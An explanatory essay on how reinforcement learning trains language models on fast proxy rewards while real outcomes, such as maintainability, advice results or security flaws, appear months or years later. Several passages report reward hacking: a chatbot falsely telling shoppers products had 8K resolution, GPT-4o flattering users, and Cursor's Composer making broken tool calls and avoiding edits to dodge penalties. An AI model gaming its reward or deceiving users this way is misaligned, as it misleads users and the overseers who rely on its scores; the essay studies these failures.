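# Fast training loops and slow real-world outcomes in reinforcement learning

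## How models are rewarded, and when the effects of their work are known

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a grader scores each act with a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the program to make highly rewarded acts more likely. Companies that build large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and coding agents that edit files and run commands on their own) use reinforcement learning late in a model's development. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI starts with a model that can already predict text, trains it to imitate a broad set of good responses, and only then runs reinforcement learning.

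A model can receive a reward within seconds of writing code or giving advice, but the effects on the company that runs the code or the person who follows the advice may take months or years to appear.

### The training loop

Each round of training begins with a task, such as a maths problem or a software bug. The model attempts it, usually several times, and a grader gives each attempt a reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, to make attempts that earned higher rewards more likely. The next round starts with the updated model.

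A model's policy is its current way of behaving. Given an input x, the policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible output y, and training changes those probabilities. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved during training. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final answer or the last edited file. Each rollout then receives a reward.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook on training language models, gives the general shape of an update:

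change in weights ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(y|x)

The second factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make output y more likely. Ψ is a single number for how good the output was. The weights move in that direction if Ψ is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Algorithms differ mainly in how they compute Ψ. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a simple method for its R1 models, in which the model attempts the same question 16 times and each attempt is compared with the other 15 (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*).

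Ψ = (reward − the group's average reward) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of the 16 attempts pass and earn a reward of 1, while 12 fail and earn 0, each pass has a Ψ of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers often also discourage large changes to the model. For example, the training objective in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a fixed reference copy of the model.

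Each update changes the model only slightly, so developers make many of them. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first of the R1 models, with 10,400 updates, using 32 questions for each. The model attempted each question several times, which produced more than five million graded attempts in about 198 hours.

In principle, the reward can come later. Reinforcement learning algorithms aim to maximise the return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of all future rewards, in which a factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight. But the sum can include only rewards that somebody has observed and recorded. Lambert notes that many implementations for language models treat the whole output as a single action. When that action gets one score and the episode ends there, the return leaves out everything that happens afterwards.

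### Where the reward comes from

The grader can be a program, a person or another model. In *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, Liu, Yang and Qian (2025) divide the field's data sets in much the same way.

Automatic tests take the fewest resources to run. For a maths problem with a known answer, a program compares the model's final answer with the stored one. For a programming problem, it compiles the code and runs it against test cases written in advance. Researchers call training with these tests "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". *Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025) points out that it is limited to tasks for which a checking program and labelled data exist.

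Developers use human ratings for tasks with no single right answer. People usually compare two outputs and pick the better one. They cannot do this for millions of rollouts, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to a sample of their choices. A standard way to fit it is with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out in statistical terms. It gives each output a score, and the probability that a person prefers one output to another depends on the difference between their scores. The reward model then grades rollouts in the raters' place. OpenAI trained its early InstructGPT models "with humans in the loop", and in January 2022 it announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that they had become the default for its developer customers. Users of a finished product can also rate outputs by clicking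 thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Having another model do the rating lowers the cost of human labour. *Cooper* (2025) traces the method to work from 2022 in which an AI system, guided by written principles, compared responses in place of people. DeepSeek, for example, had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judge pairs of responses for helpfulness. It rated each pair four times, with the responses in random order to cancel any preference for the first or second position. DeepSeek kept only the 66,000 pairs with clearly different scores and trained a reward model on them.

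Developers combine these sources of reward. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the response. It says the relative weights of these shape how the model behaves.

A rater judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, which Silver and Sutton (2025) call "prejudgement" in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. For example, an expert may approve a health assistant's advice without seeing what happens to the user's health. Automatic tests come closer to measuring real consequences because they run the code, but they run it only on cases the test's author thought of, not in the business that will depend on it.

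### A database redesign

Suppose a furniture shop asks a coding agent to redesign its database because the daily sales report has become slow. The old design keeps customers, orders and products in separate tables. The agent merges them into one wide table, in which every order has its own copy of the customer's address and the product's description, and updates the code to match. The automatic tests pass in a minute, an engineer reviews and accepts the change the same day, and the report is now fast. Nine months later, the shop wants to let customers keep two delivery addresses, and after that to sell in a second currency. New features are now slow to build, because each one requires correcting thousands of duplicated entries and all the code that relies on them.

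The company wanted a database that would stay easy to change. That is the target outcome, the late result that people care about. The test result and the reviewer's approval are proxies, early and measurable signals used in its place. If a developer had used this task for training, the redesign would have been one rollout with a high reward, and the next update would have made such designs more likely. The trouble nine months later would not have affected the weights.

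The shop is invented, but software engineers have long called its problem technical debt, the extra work that a shortcut taken now creates later. *Prioritizing Technical Debt in Database Normalization* (2018) applies the idea to database design decisions that make later changes "inevitable and more expensive to carry out". *Identifying and Managing Technical Debt in Database Normalization* (2017) singles out poorly normalised tables, roughly those that store the same fact in more than one place, and likens their effect on maintenance costs to interest on a loan. *Technical Debt in Data-Intensive Software Systems* (2019) gives examples of database flaws that cause problems in the surrounding software, although Muse, Nagy and colleagues (2022) note in *FIXME* that its model came without empirical evidence.

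The agent's design was not clearly a mistake. Splitting data into well-normalised tables takes effort and expertise, and a merged table can be quicker to read. If the shop had never changed its business, the redesign might have served it well for years. How much trouble the design causes depends on what the company later needs the software to do, which is one reason the reviewer could not work this out from the code alone.

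### The argument

The difficulty in the example generalises into an argument with four premises.

1. Training needs many updates, each with a reward soon after the act.
2. Much of what people want from code, advice and agent actions shows only months or years later.
3. So the reward must come from something observed early.
4. Early signals can come apart from late outcomes, and training on them can widen the difference.

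Conclusion: a model may improve on the early signal while nobody knows whether it improves on the late outcome.

The first premise rests on how the training loop works. Lambert describes thousands or millions of batches with an update after each, and algorithms that learn from recently generated samples rather than a store of old ones. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives fast verification as one condition for a task to suit training. If a checker can verify any solution in a few seconds, the developer can make many updates with a lot of information in each. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, says in IBM's *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future* that physical experience is slower to collect than simulated experience. *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, published in the newsletter Interconnects in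 2025, was mildly pessimistic about training on tasks whose feedback takes hours or days, partly because slow feedback allows few of the many tries that hard problems need.

Long tasks are hard to learn even when the reward comes promptly at the end. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) found in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* that, on extremely hard maths problems, rewarding only the final answer produced no progress, while rewarding completed segments did. Their result concerns the length of the attempt, and a delay between the attempt and its reward is a separate difficulty. Premise 1 would be false if a model could learn what it needs from few updates, or from rewards that arrive months after the act.

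Premise 2 is about the world, not about training. The essay on verification gives the example of a novel diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), which takes a moment to propose and years to test on a population. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that the value of advice in general often lies in the results of the decisions the user then makes, not in the text itself. Silver and Sutton add that a step towards a distant goal, such as better health or a new material, may bring no immediate benefit and may even do harm in the short term. The premise is worded as "much" rather than "all" because some work, such as a correct sum, is correct at once and stays so. It would be false if nearly everything people value in such work were visible by the time the task ended, or within a few days.

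The third premise follows from the first two. If rewards must come soon and the outcomes come late, something other than those outcomes has to supply the reward. Some proposals try to avoid this problem. Silver and Sutton want agents that go on learning for months or years from measurements such as a user's resting heart rate or exam results. Others would keep the loop fast and predict the outcome. Liang and colleagues have a model simulate what happens after the user acts on the advice, and collect the rating only then. Brown (2026), in the talk *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, discusses simulators and judgments made in hindsight for agents whose success has no simple test. A simulated outcome is still an early proxy, although it is aimed directly at the later result. Premise 3 would be false if the late outcomes themselves, or a faithful enough reproduction of them,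 could reach the model in time to train it.

Premise 4 makes two claims, that early signals can diverge from late outcomes and that training can widen the gap. Liang and colleagues tested both in a simulated marketplace. A chatbot advised a shopper on three products whose features only the chatbot could see. The shopper, played by a larger language model, chose one product or none and immediately rated the service. The experimenters also computed a true utility: −1 if the product failed the shopper's requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. As the chatbot trained on the immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. In one exchange, the trained chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the shopper had asked for, when neither did. The experiment shows how the divergence can arise, but it doesn't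 measure how common it is among real customers, since the shoppers were simulated and the "later" outcome was only one step away.

DeepSeek saw something similar in a real training run. With the helpfulness reward model as grader, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, went down. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the grader. In R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 updates. Epoch AI, a research organisation, interviewed people about training environments, and they consistently named resistance to reward hacking as a mark of quality. DeepSeek could catch the problem because contest scores are available quickly, whereas the furniture shop had no second measurement that was as quick.

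In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, among other changes, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Internal evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. After release, the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release, and wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its early assessment, the company attributed the problem to several changes in combination, so the ratings may be only part of the cause. The episode is good evidence that user approval can mislead, but it says little about outcomes that take months, because the fault surfaced within days. Premise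 4 would be false if every policy change that raised the proxy also raised the target outcome, however long training continued.

This conclusion is about what people know, and models may also be getting better at the late outcome. Suppose a developer compares two checkpoints of the agent that redesigned the shop's database, and the newer one passes more tests and gets more approvals. Its databases may be easier or harder to extend. To find out, the developer would have to wait until companies had spent months building on them, and by then would probably be training a different model.

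## How fast the training loop runs, and what a delayed reward does to it

Premise 1 is that training needs many updates, with a reward soon after each act. Whether it holds depends partly on how quickly developers update, finish and retire their models, because an outcome that arrives after a developer has replaced a model is of little use for training that model.

### From one update to a model's retirement

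DeepSeek's R1-Zero run made 10,400 updates in 198 hours, an average of one every 69 seconds. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *APRIL* that producing the attempts typically takes more than 90% of the running time in this kind of training. When they let a model write answers of up to 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) to maths questions, more than half of the answers ended within a few thousand tokens, but some ran almost to the limit. In the standard arrangement, no update happens until the slowest attempt in the batch has finished, so if an agent works on a task for three hours, each update takes at least three hours, even if grading is instant. The loop cadence is the time from the model's act to the update that uses its reward.

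The whole R1-Zero run took just over eight days, and new models come out every couple of months. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives an earliest retirement date for each current version of Claude, the company's language model. These dates appear to be one year after release. For example, Anthropic's *Release notes* record the launch of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and its earliest retirement date is 1 September 2027. If the same pattern holds for the Opus models, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 between February and September 2026, at intervals of 42 to 70 days.

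A model stays in service for much longer than it remains the newest. Anthropic withdrew Opus 4.1 after 12 months and Sonnet 4.5 after 14. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 for developers on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release. It gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models. Models leave consumer products sooner. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in January that it would remove the Instant and Thinking versions of GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February, about six months after adding them.

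Suppose Opus 4.6 had redesigned the furniture shop's database on the day Anthropic released the model in February 2026. The trouble would have come to light nine months later, in early November. Customers could still use Opus 4.6 then, so the news would have helped them decide whether to keep using it. But Anthropic had finished training it by February and had since released four newer Opus models.

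### Cursor's loop with live users

Most training tasks are simulations. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, also trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that a developer can reproduce a programmer's computer much more faithfully than the programmer. A model that plays the user brings errors of its own, and live use avoids them. Each cycle has five steps:

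1. Software in the editor records how people respond to the current checkpoint, over billions of tokens of use.
2. Cursor turns those responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the change.
4. It runs the new version on several test suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new checkpoint, and users' responses to that version feed the next cycle.

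The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Most sessions are short, and feedback reaches Composer within an hour of a suggested edit.

Short cycles keep the data "on-policy", meaning that Cursor updates the same model that produced the data. Users' reactions are a noisy reward, and even with on-policy data Cursor needs large batches to see progress. According to Jackson and colleagues, older data would make training harder still and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. For example, suppose one version asks too few clarifying questions, and users respond well to the few it asks. An update on those reactions makes the model ask more. If Cursor made ten more updates from the same reactions, each would push the model to ask still more, even though users of the latest version might already find its questions tiresome.

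Cursor tested the results on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time. The agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent a dissatisfied follow-up 3.13% less often, and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains are small, but they were measured on people at work rather than on a benchmark. Jackson and colleagues do not state how long an edit had to persist to count, but a reward used in a five-hour cycle cannot depend on whether the code is still there a month later, let alone on whether it is easy to maintain.

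Composer also learned to exploit the reward in two ways. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Part of the reward also came from the edits the model made. Composer could not be penalized for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor noticed in its monitoring that the share of responses with edits had begun to drop steeply, and changed the reward.

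Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such exploits harder to get away with, because real users complain where a simulated test would record a higher score. Each exploit then works like a bug report. The argument holds for faults that users or monitoring can detect quickly. The same loop would have counted the shop's merged tables as a success, since the owner was content for nine months.

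Cursor also uses other kinds of evidence, but more slowly. *Recursive Model Improvement* (Robinson, 2026) describes an outer loop, in which user comments and A/B tests guide the design of evaluations and harder training tasks, and an inner loop, which trains the model on those tasks with fast rewards. A problem that took three months to appear could still lead to a new training task for the next model, even though it appeared too late to affect the reward for the action that caused it.

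### Waiting for each outcome, or collecting them continuously

Suppose a developer wants to reward a coding agent for the state of the software 90 days after the work, and training needs 1,000 updates. How long training takes depends on whether each update must wait for the outcome of the previous one.

| Arrangement | Time for 1,000 updates | Policy that produced the data for the last update |
|---|---|---|
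| Reward after half an hour, updates in sequence | 21 days | The current one |
| Reward after 90 days, updates in sequence | 246 years | The current one |
| Reward after 90 days, outcomes collected continuously | 111 days | The one at the start |

In the third arrangement, the agent works for customers every day while the developer waits. The first outcomes arrive on day 90, and a new batch arrives every half hour after that. Because the developer waits 90 days only once, training takes less than four months instead of 246 years.

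The model could not change during the first 90 days because no rewards had arrived. The 1,000 updates between day 90 and day 111 therefore all use work that the starting model did in the first 21 days. The developer does not learn how a changed model's work turned out until day 180. All the data in this run is stale, meaning that it comes from an older policy than the one now in training.

Stale data causes trouble because the update rule averages over outputs that the current model would write, and an older model wrote the stale ones. A developer can correct for this by weighting each old output by π_new(y|x) ÷ π_old(y|x), so that outputs the new model is more likely to write than the old one count for more. But the probability of a long output is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so small differences compound. If the new model makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely,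 the weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If it makes each 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. With weights this uneven, a few outputs dominate the update.

Weighting the old model's outputs cannot add an output that it never wrote. This is also why 1,000 updates in sequence differ from a single update on 1,000 times as much data. A model that fails every attempt at a hard problem learns nothing from it, but after some training on easier problems it may begin to succeed, and it can then learn from those successes. If a developer collects all the data from the starting model, the data will include only successes that model could already produce.

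Training on data from slightly older versions of the model seems harmless. To keep slow attempts from holding up a batch, Zhou and colleagues start 512 attempts, update the model as soon as 256 have finished, and let the new version complete the others in the next round. About 40% of the tokens in a typical batch came from earlier versions. On a set of competition maths problems, most learning curves were nearly identical to those of ordinary training, and some runs ended with higher accuracy. But no attempt spanned more than five versions, and they warn that data spanning many more might do damage. They tested two fairly small models, and only on maths.

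A 90-day outcome would be much staler, arriving 4,320 updates late at one update every half hour, or 432 versions late in a cycle like Cursor's. The developer could avoid this by updating only once every 90 days, on a very large batch. All the data would then be on-policy, but the model would get only about four updates a year.

### What bandit theory promises

Mathematicians have studied delayed rewards in a simpler setting called a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A learner chooses repeatedly from a fixed list of options and sees the reward only for the option it chose. Its regret is the reward it would have earned by always choosing the best option, minus the reward it earned.

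Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, proved that in one version of the problem a delay merely adds to the regret:

expected regret with delay ≤ expected regret without delay + Σᵢ Δᵢ × E[Gᵢ*]

Here Δᵢ is how much less option i earns on average than the best option, and Gᵢ* is the largest number of outcomes for option i outstanding at any one time. Suppose a developer chooses one of two database designs for a new customer every day, the worse design earns 0.1 less on average, and outcomes take up to 90 days. At most 90 outcomes are ever outstanding, so the delay reduces total reward by at most 0.1 × 90 = 9 units, no matter how many years the developer continues.

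The proof uses a queue for each option to store its outcomes as they arrive. When an ordinary learning algorithm, built for immediate feedback, selects option i, it immediately receives an outcome from i's queue if there is one. If the queue is empty, the system keeps choosing i in the real world until an outcome arrives. Using stored outcomes doesn't impair learning, because an outcome of option i from three months ago is statistically as good as one from today.

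That last step holds only if outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Otherwise, delay does more harm. Joulani and colleagues handle rewards that may change arbitrarily from day to day by running several copies of the learner, each of which waits for the outcome of its last choice before choosing again. A 90-day delay requires 91 copies, and each receives 1/91 of the data. If regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of decisions, the upper bound on regret becomes about 9.5 (√91) times larger.

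Later work softened this conclusion. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives the best possible regret for arbitrarily changing rewards as roughly √(TK) + √D, for T decisions, K options and a total delay D summed over all decisions. Delay is again an added term, but it grows as decisions accumulate. Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, extended the analysis to tasks with many steps and also found that regret depends on the number of attempts plus the total delay. With a constant delay, the average regret per attempt still shrinks towards zero.

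These theorems show that a learner can use rewards that arrive months late. Like a language model in training, a bandit learner constantly changes its policy, but its list of options stays fixed, so an old outcome for option i remains evidence about option i. A language model's options are all the texts it could write, which are far too many to try. After some updates it writes programs that no earlier version wrote, and the developer has to guess from old outcomes how the new programs will do.

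The world also changes, which breaks the assumption of a fixed distribution. Over 90 days, new versions of software libraries come out, customers change their plans, and the people who maintain the code may get better AI tools. A design that caused trouble in spring might be fine by autumn. The theorems for changing rewards allow for this, but they compare the learner with the best fixed strategy in hindsight, which may itself be poor if the right design keeps changing.

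For the additive result, Joulani and colleagues also assume that the length of a delay is unrelated to the outcome. Bad database designs may well break this assumption. If the worst ones fail within weeks while moderately bad ones fail after a year, the outcomes received by any given date are not a fair sample.

### How much a model learns from each attempt

Long tasks create another problem even when the reward is prompt, because one reward contains little information. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Each token is one of about 100,000 possibilities, so it can carry at most roughly 16 bits of information. Most text is partly predictable, so Ord estimates the actual figure at about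 3 bits per token for most of pre-training.

A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit of information for the whole attempt. For a model that passes with probability p, the information is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). This equals 1 bit when p is 0.5, but falls to 0.47 bits at 0.9 and 0.08 bits at 0.99 because the result is easier to predict. DeepSeek's reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per problem, so the reward gave less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 model needed about a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, which would give less than a millionth of a bit per token. He quotes the software engineer Steve Newman, who pointed out that a model trained on month-long projects would get "one bit of learning per month" and so improve slowly.

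Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and the amounts models actually learn may differ less. Ord also notes that graders can give partial scores, which contain more than one bit, and that a bit about whether the work succeeded may be worth more than many bits about the wording of a careless internet comment.

Newman's remark concerns the task horizon, the time the task itself takes. A month-long project uses a month of computing for each pass-or-fail result. The nine months after the database redesign use no computing, because the agent has finished, so the delay doesn't change the number of bits per token. A developer can also start 10,000 month-long projects together and get up to 10,000 bits at the end of the month, although the computing bill is enormous. A late outcome may also contain more information than a test result, since a record of nine months'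 maintenance shows which changes were slow and why.

Working in parallel doesn't speed up decisions that depend on earlier results. Epoch AI notes that researchers will discover fewer improvements if they need weeks to see whether a new algorithm works. It quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who considers this bottleneck the strongest reason to expect AI progress to take a long time. He says researchers can run some experiments at once, but they need the results to choose the next set. If they needed outcomes that take 90 days to arrive to compare two training methods, the delay would slow them in the same way, even if they collected data continuously.

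### Why longer tasks have not slowed progress

In April 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel offered a prize for explaining why AI progress hadn't slowed as developers moved on to longer tasks. Progress seemed as fast as before, or faster. In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, Patel (2026) recalls two reasons people had for expecting a slowdown. An agent may need to do days of work before anyone can tell whether it did it right, which lowers the reward signal per unit of computing. Developers had also already multiplied the computing they used for reinforcement learning many times over, and they could not quickly repeat that increase.

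Part of the answer may be that developers waste less. In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, Goedecke argues that serious bugs affect training efficiency more than clever ideas do. He cites an early GPT-4 run that reportedly added up many small numbers in too imprecise a format. Fixing such bugs could make up for much of the lost signal. He also suggests that models got better at long tasks through traits such as persistence and familiarity with tools, which developers can train into models without vast amounts of compute. Finally, he suggests that progress may have slowed, and that people are bad at noticing this once a model's ability is close to their own.

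Developers have also found ways to get more than one signal from a long attempt. Cursor's agents can produce hundreds of thousands of tokens in one attempt, and a single bad tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how developers insert a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and measure how it changes the model's next-token probabilities. They then train the model, without the hint, towards the improved probabilities at that point. However, Malde (2026), in *Scaling up Continual Learning*, reports that related techniques have problems on long attempts with many tool calls.

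Cursor also made 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for its predecessor. In one type, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model must rebuild it so that the original tests pass. Such a task can be long and difficult, but the tests can still provide an immediate, reliable check at the end.

Human experts also supply part of the training signal. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, an essay by Patel, quotes the researcher Beren Millidge attributing much of the improvement on benchmarks to billions of dollars spent on doctors, scientists and other specialists. These experts write questions with example answers and reasoning, which the AI model learns to imitate token by token. This gives it a much denser signal than a pass-or-fail reward.

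These answers explain how developers cope with long tasks, but most do little about a long wait after the task ends. Cursor can write a hint about a missing tool because the error message appears at once. A hint about the merged tables would require somebody to know on the day of the redesign that merging them was a mistake. The fast progress that puzzled Patel is therefore poor evidence that outcome delay does no harm. Ord guesses that reinforcement learning builds deep skill in the areas that developers train on and less breadth elsewhere. If so, progress could look fast on tasks with quick checks regardless of progress on tasks with late outcomes. Whether skill from short tasks carries over to long ones is still an open question.

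Expert examples are an exception. An engineer who once spent a year repairing a badly designed database will write a different example answer from one who never did, and a model that imitates the answer benefits from that experience without waiting a year. Pre-training may do the same on a larger scale. *The Scale Problem in AI*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, argues that a model trained on short episodes will struggle to predict anything that takes longer to unfold, but concedes that language models partly avoid this problem because people's written descriptions already pick out what matters over the long term. This knowledge comes from the outcomes of past human work, so it may not cover mistakes peculiar to AI agents.

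### The part of premise 1 that survives

Current methods need many updates in sequence, because each version of the model produces the successes from which the next one learns. But rewards don't have to arrive within minutes of the action. Cursor's cycle takes five hours, and bandit theory shows that an algorithm can still learn with much longer delays when its options and environment stay the same. In language-model training, the reward has to arrive while the policy that earned it still resembles the one being trained, and while the world still responds to the model's work in much the same way.

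The number of model versions between an action and its reward is therefore a better measure of lateness than the number of days. Nobody knows exactly how many versions are too many, and five is only the most that Zhou and colleagues' method happened to produce. If five were the limit, a developer who rewarded outcomes measured after 90 days could update the model once every 18 days, or about 20 times a year. At that rate, R1-Zero's 10,400 updates would take more than 500 years.

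## What outcome delay is, and how large it is for different tasks

Outcome delay is the time from the end of a task until people can observe the result they care about. For the furniture shop's database it was nine months.

### Delay, length, labour and disagreement

An agent that ports a large program to another programming language may work for weeks. If the old program has thorough tests, the developer can run them on the new version and learn within minutes whether it behaves the same way. The task horizon is long, but there is almost no outcome delay. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes two software projects that would each take a person years. The agents wrote tests, used them to keep improving the program, and completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work.

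Career advice can have a long outcome delay. A model needs only a few seconds to advise a nurse to retrain as a lawyer, but she may need ten years to find out whether the advice was good.

Published task horizons usually measure human working time. *Rethinking Environments for Long-Horizon Work* (Garg, 2026) explains that a model with a "sixteen-hour horizon" can do tasks that take people sixteen hours, at some stated success rate, but may itself need far less time. For example, changing the colours throughout a large spreadsheet could take an analyst days, while an agent can write a short script to do it. The agent's own running time is the relevant measure for a training loop.

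Whether time counts as horizon or outcome delay depends on where the task ends. Garg describes an agent that repairs a failed software deployment and requests a new deployment. The request doesn't establish that the system now works, so a grader has to read the logs afterwards. If the task ends with the request, the minutes that follow are outcome delay, but if the agent must also check the logs, they are part of the horizon. In drug development, the years spent on clinical trials are outcome delay for a model that proposes a molecule, but part of the horizon for one that has to bring a medicine to market.

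Checking can also take a lot of work when the outcome is not delayed. The sum of two 900-digit numbers is right or wrong as soon as someone writes it down, but checking it by hand is slow. Extra checkers can share that work, but they cannot make a five-year effect on somebody's heart appear in one year. A long delay also does not imply a lot of work at the end of it. *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) studied security flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The median fix changed seven lines of code, both for flaws less than a year old and for those more than four years old.

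Disagreement about what counts as good is a separate problem, because waiting doesn't settle it. Ten years later, the nurse may earn twice as much but see her children half as often. She and her husband could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the advice was good.

### Effect, notice and attribution

A result can supply a reward only after somebody knows that it happened and which act produced it. Outcome delay therefore has three parts:

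outcome delay = time until the effect occurs + time until someone notices it + time until someone can attribute it to the model's act

At the shop, the merged tables had no bad effect for nearly all of the nine months. The programmers then quickly noticed that new features had become slow to build, and they might have needed a week or two to trace this to the redesign.

Most of the delay in repairing a security flaw is the time it takes to detect it. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) counts a flaw as exploitable from the release of the code that contains it until users install the fix. According to the *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a report on software hosted by GitHub, a flaw typically goes undetected for 218 weeks. Developers then take 4.4 weeks to release a fix, users receive an alert 10 weeks later, and those who apply the fix take about a week to do so. Detection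 accounts for 93% of the total. According to the report, 218 weeks is probably an overestimate, because security notices often list every version before the fixed one as affected, including versions that may never have had the flaw.

The cause of a failure is easiest to find when the failure leaves clear evidence of it. *SoK* (2026) tracked 6,946 kernel bugs from the first crash recorded by an automated tester to the repair. Developers quickly fixed faults that leave a clear signature, such as the use of a null pointer, but took longer to fix hangs, in which the system stops responding.

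Even a bug with a known cause may be hard to trace to a model. When kernel developers fix a bug, they conventionally name the earlier change that caused it, so there is a good record of which code was at fault. From January 2026 they also asked contributors to label AI-assisted changes. Beale reports that they dropped the label in October because only about 10% of changes in one development cycle carried it, while AI use was "far more widespread". Anyone who wanted to reward a model for its kernel code could not have relied on these labels to find that code.

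It may never be possible to tell how the advice affected the nurse's career, because nobody can observe the career she would have had if she had stayed in nursing. A researcher could estimate the average effect of the advice by comparing thousands of people who received different advice, but that would not give a reliable reward for one conversation.

### How long security flaws stay hidden

Beale examined 18,726 fixes for recorded security flaws in the Linux kernel. From 2022 to 2025, the median flaw was between 3.1 and 3.4 years old when developers fixed it. In 2026 the median rose to 4.9 years.

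Detection had sped up, even though the rise suggests the opposite. AI tools came into wide use during 2026, and by the third quarter developers were fixing code more than six months old at about three times the earlier rate, after an allowance for better record-keeping. Many of the flaws they found were old, and the share older than ten years rose from about 16% to 25%. A developer therefore can't use the median age of discovered flaws to predict how long a flaw written today will stay hidden. The median also leaves out every flaw that nobody has found yet.

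Flaws missing from the data can also create a false impression of progress. Pebblebed matched some 124,000 kernel bugs of all kinds with their fixes and found that they had gone undetected for 2.1 years on average. The share found within a year rose from 0% for bugs introduced in 2010 to 69% for those introduced in 2022. Much of this increase probably comes from gaps in the records. Bugs from 2022 that are still undetected aren't in the data, so the recent bugs it includes are mostly those found quickly. Fixes made around 2010 rarely named the change they repaired, so most early bugs that were fixed quickly are missing too. Even in 2015, only 4% of kernel changes had such a label, according to Beale. Beale's own figures show almost no change from 2019 to 2025 in how often fixes of a given age needed further repair.

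Flaws last even longer in npm, the main public package library for JavaScript. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) checked about a million packages and the packages they depend on, and found 1,517 known vulnerabilities. It used survival analysis, a statistical method that counts unfixed cases too. The median time from the first vulnerable release was about 59 months to a fix and about 71 months to publication in a vulnerability database. Maintainers fixed 83% of the flaws before publication, so measuring to the publication date overstates how long it took someone to notice them. The wait was no shorter for critical flaws.

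The time until someone notices a problem depends on how hard people look, as the kernel's experience in 2026 shows. Searching more could help people notice years earlier, but it would not help the shop before the owner had thought of letting customers keep a second delivery address.

### How long a drug candidate takes

A model can propose a molecule in minutes. AJMC's *Drug Development-to-Reimbursement Timelines Show Little Progress Over a Decade* (2026) covers 519 drugs approved in the United States between 2014 and 2024. The median time from the start of human testing to insurance coverage was 9.3 years, or 7.9 for cancer drugs. The median was 8.9 years in Germany and 11.1 in France. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs clinical trials, puts the median clinical development time at 10 years in 2025. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that this was up from 8.9 years in 2024.

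So far, AI has mainly shortened the stage before these clocks start. In Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), scientists at several large drug companies say it has cut the time to create molecules and bring them into the clinic by up to half. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* reports that, among nine startups, the median time was 5.1 years from first financing to first human trial and 7.9 years from that trial to approval. Halving the first stage would therefore save roughly 2.5 years, without shortening the second.

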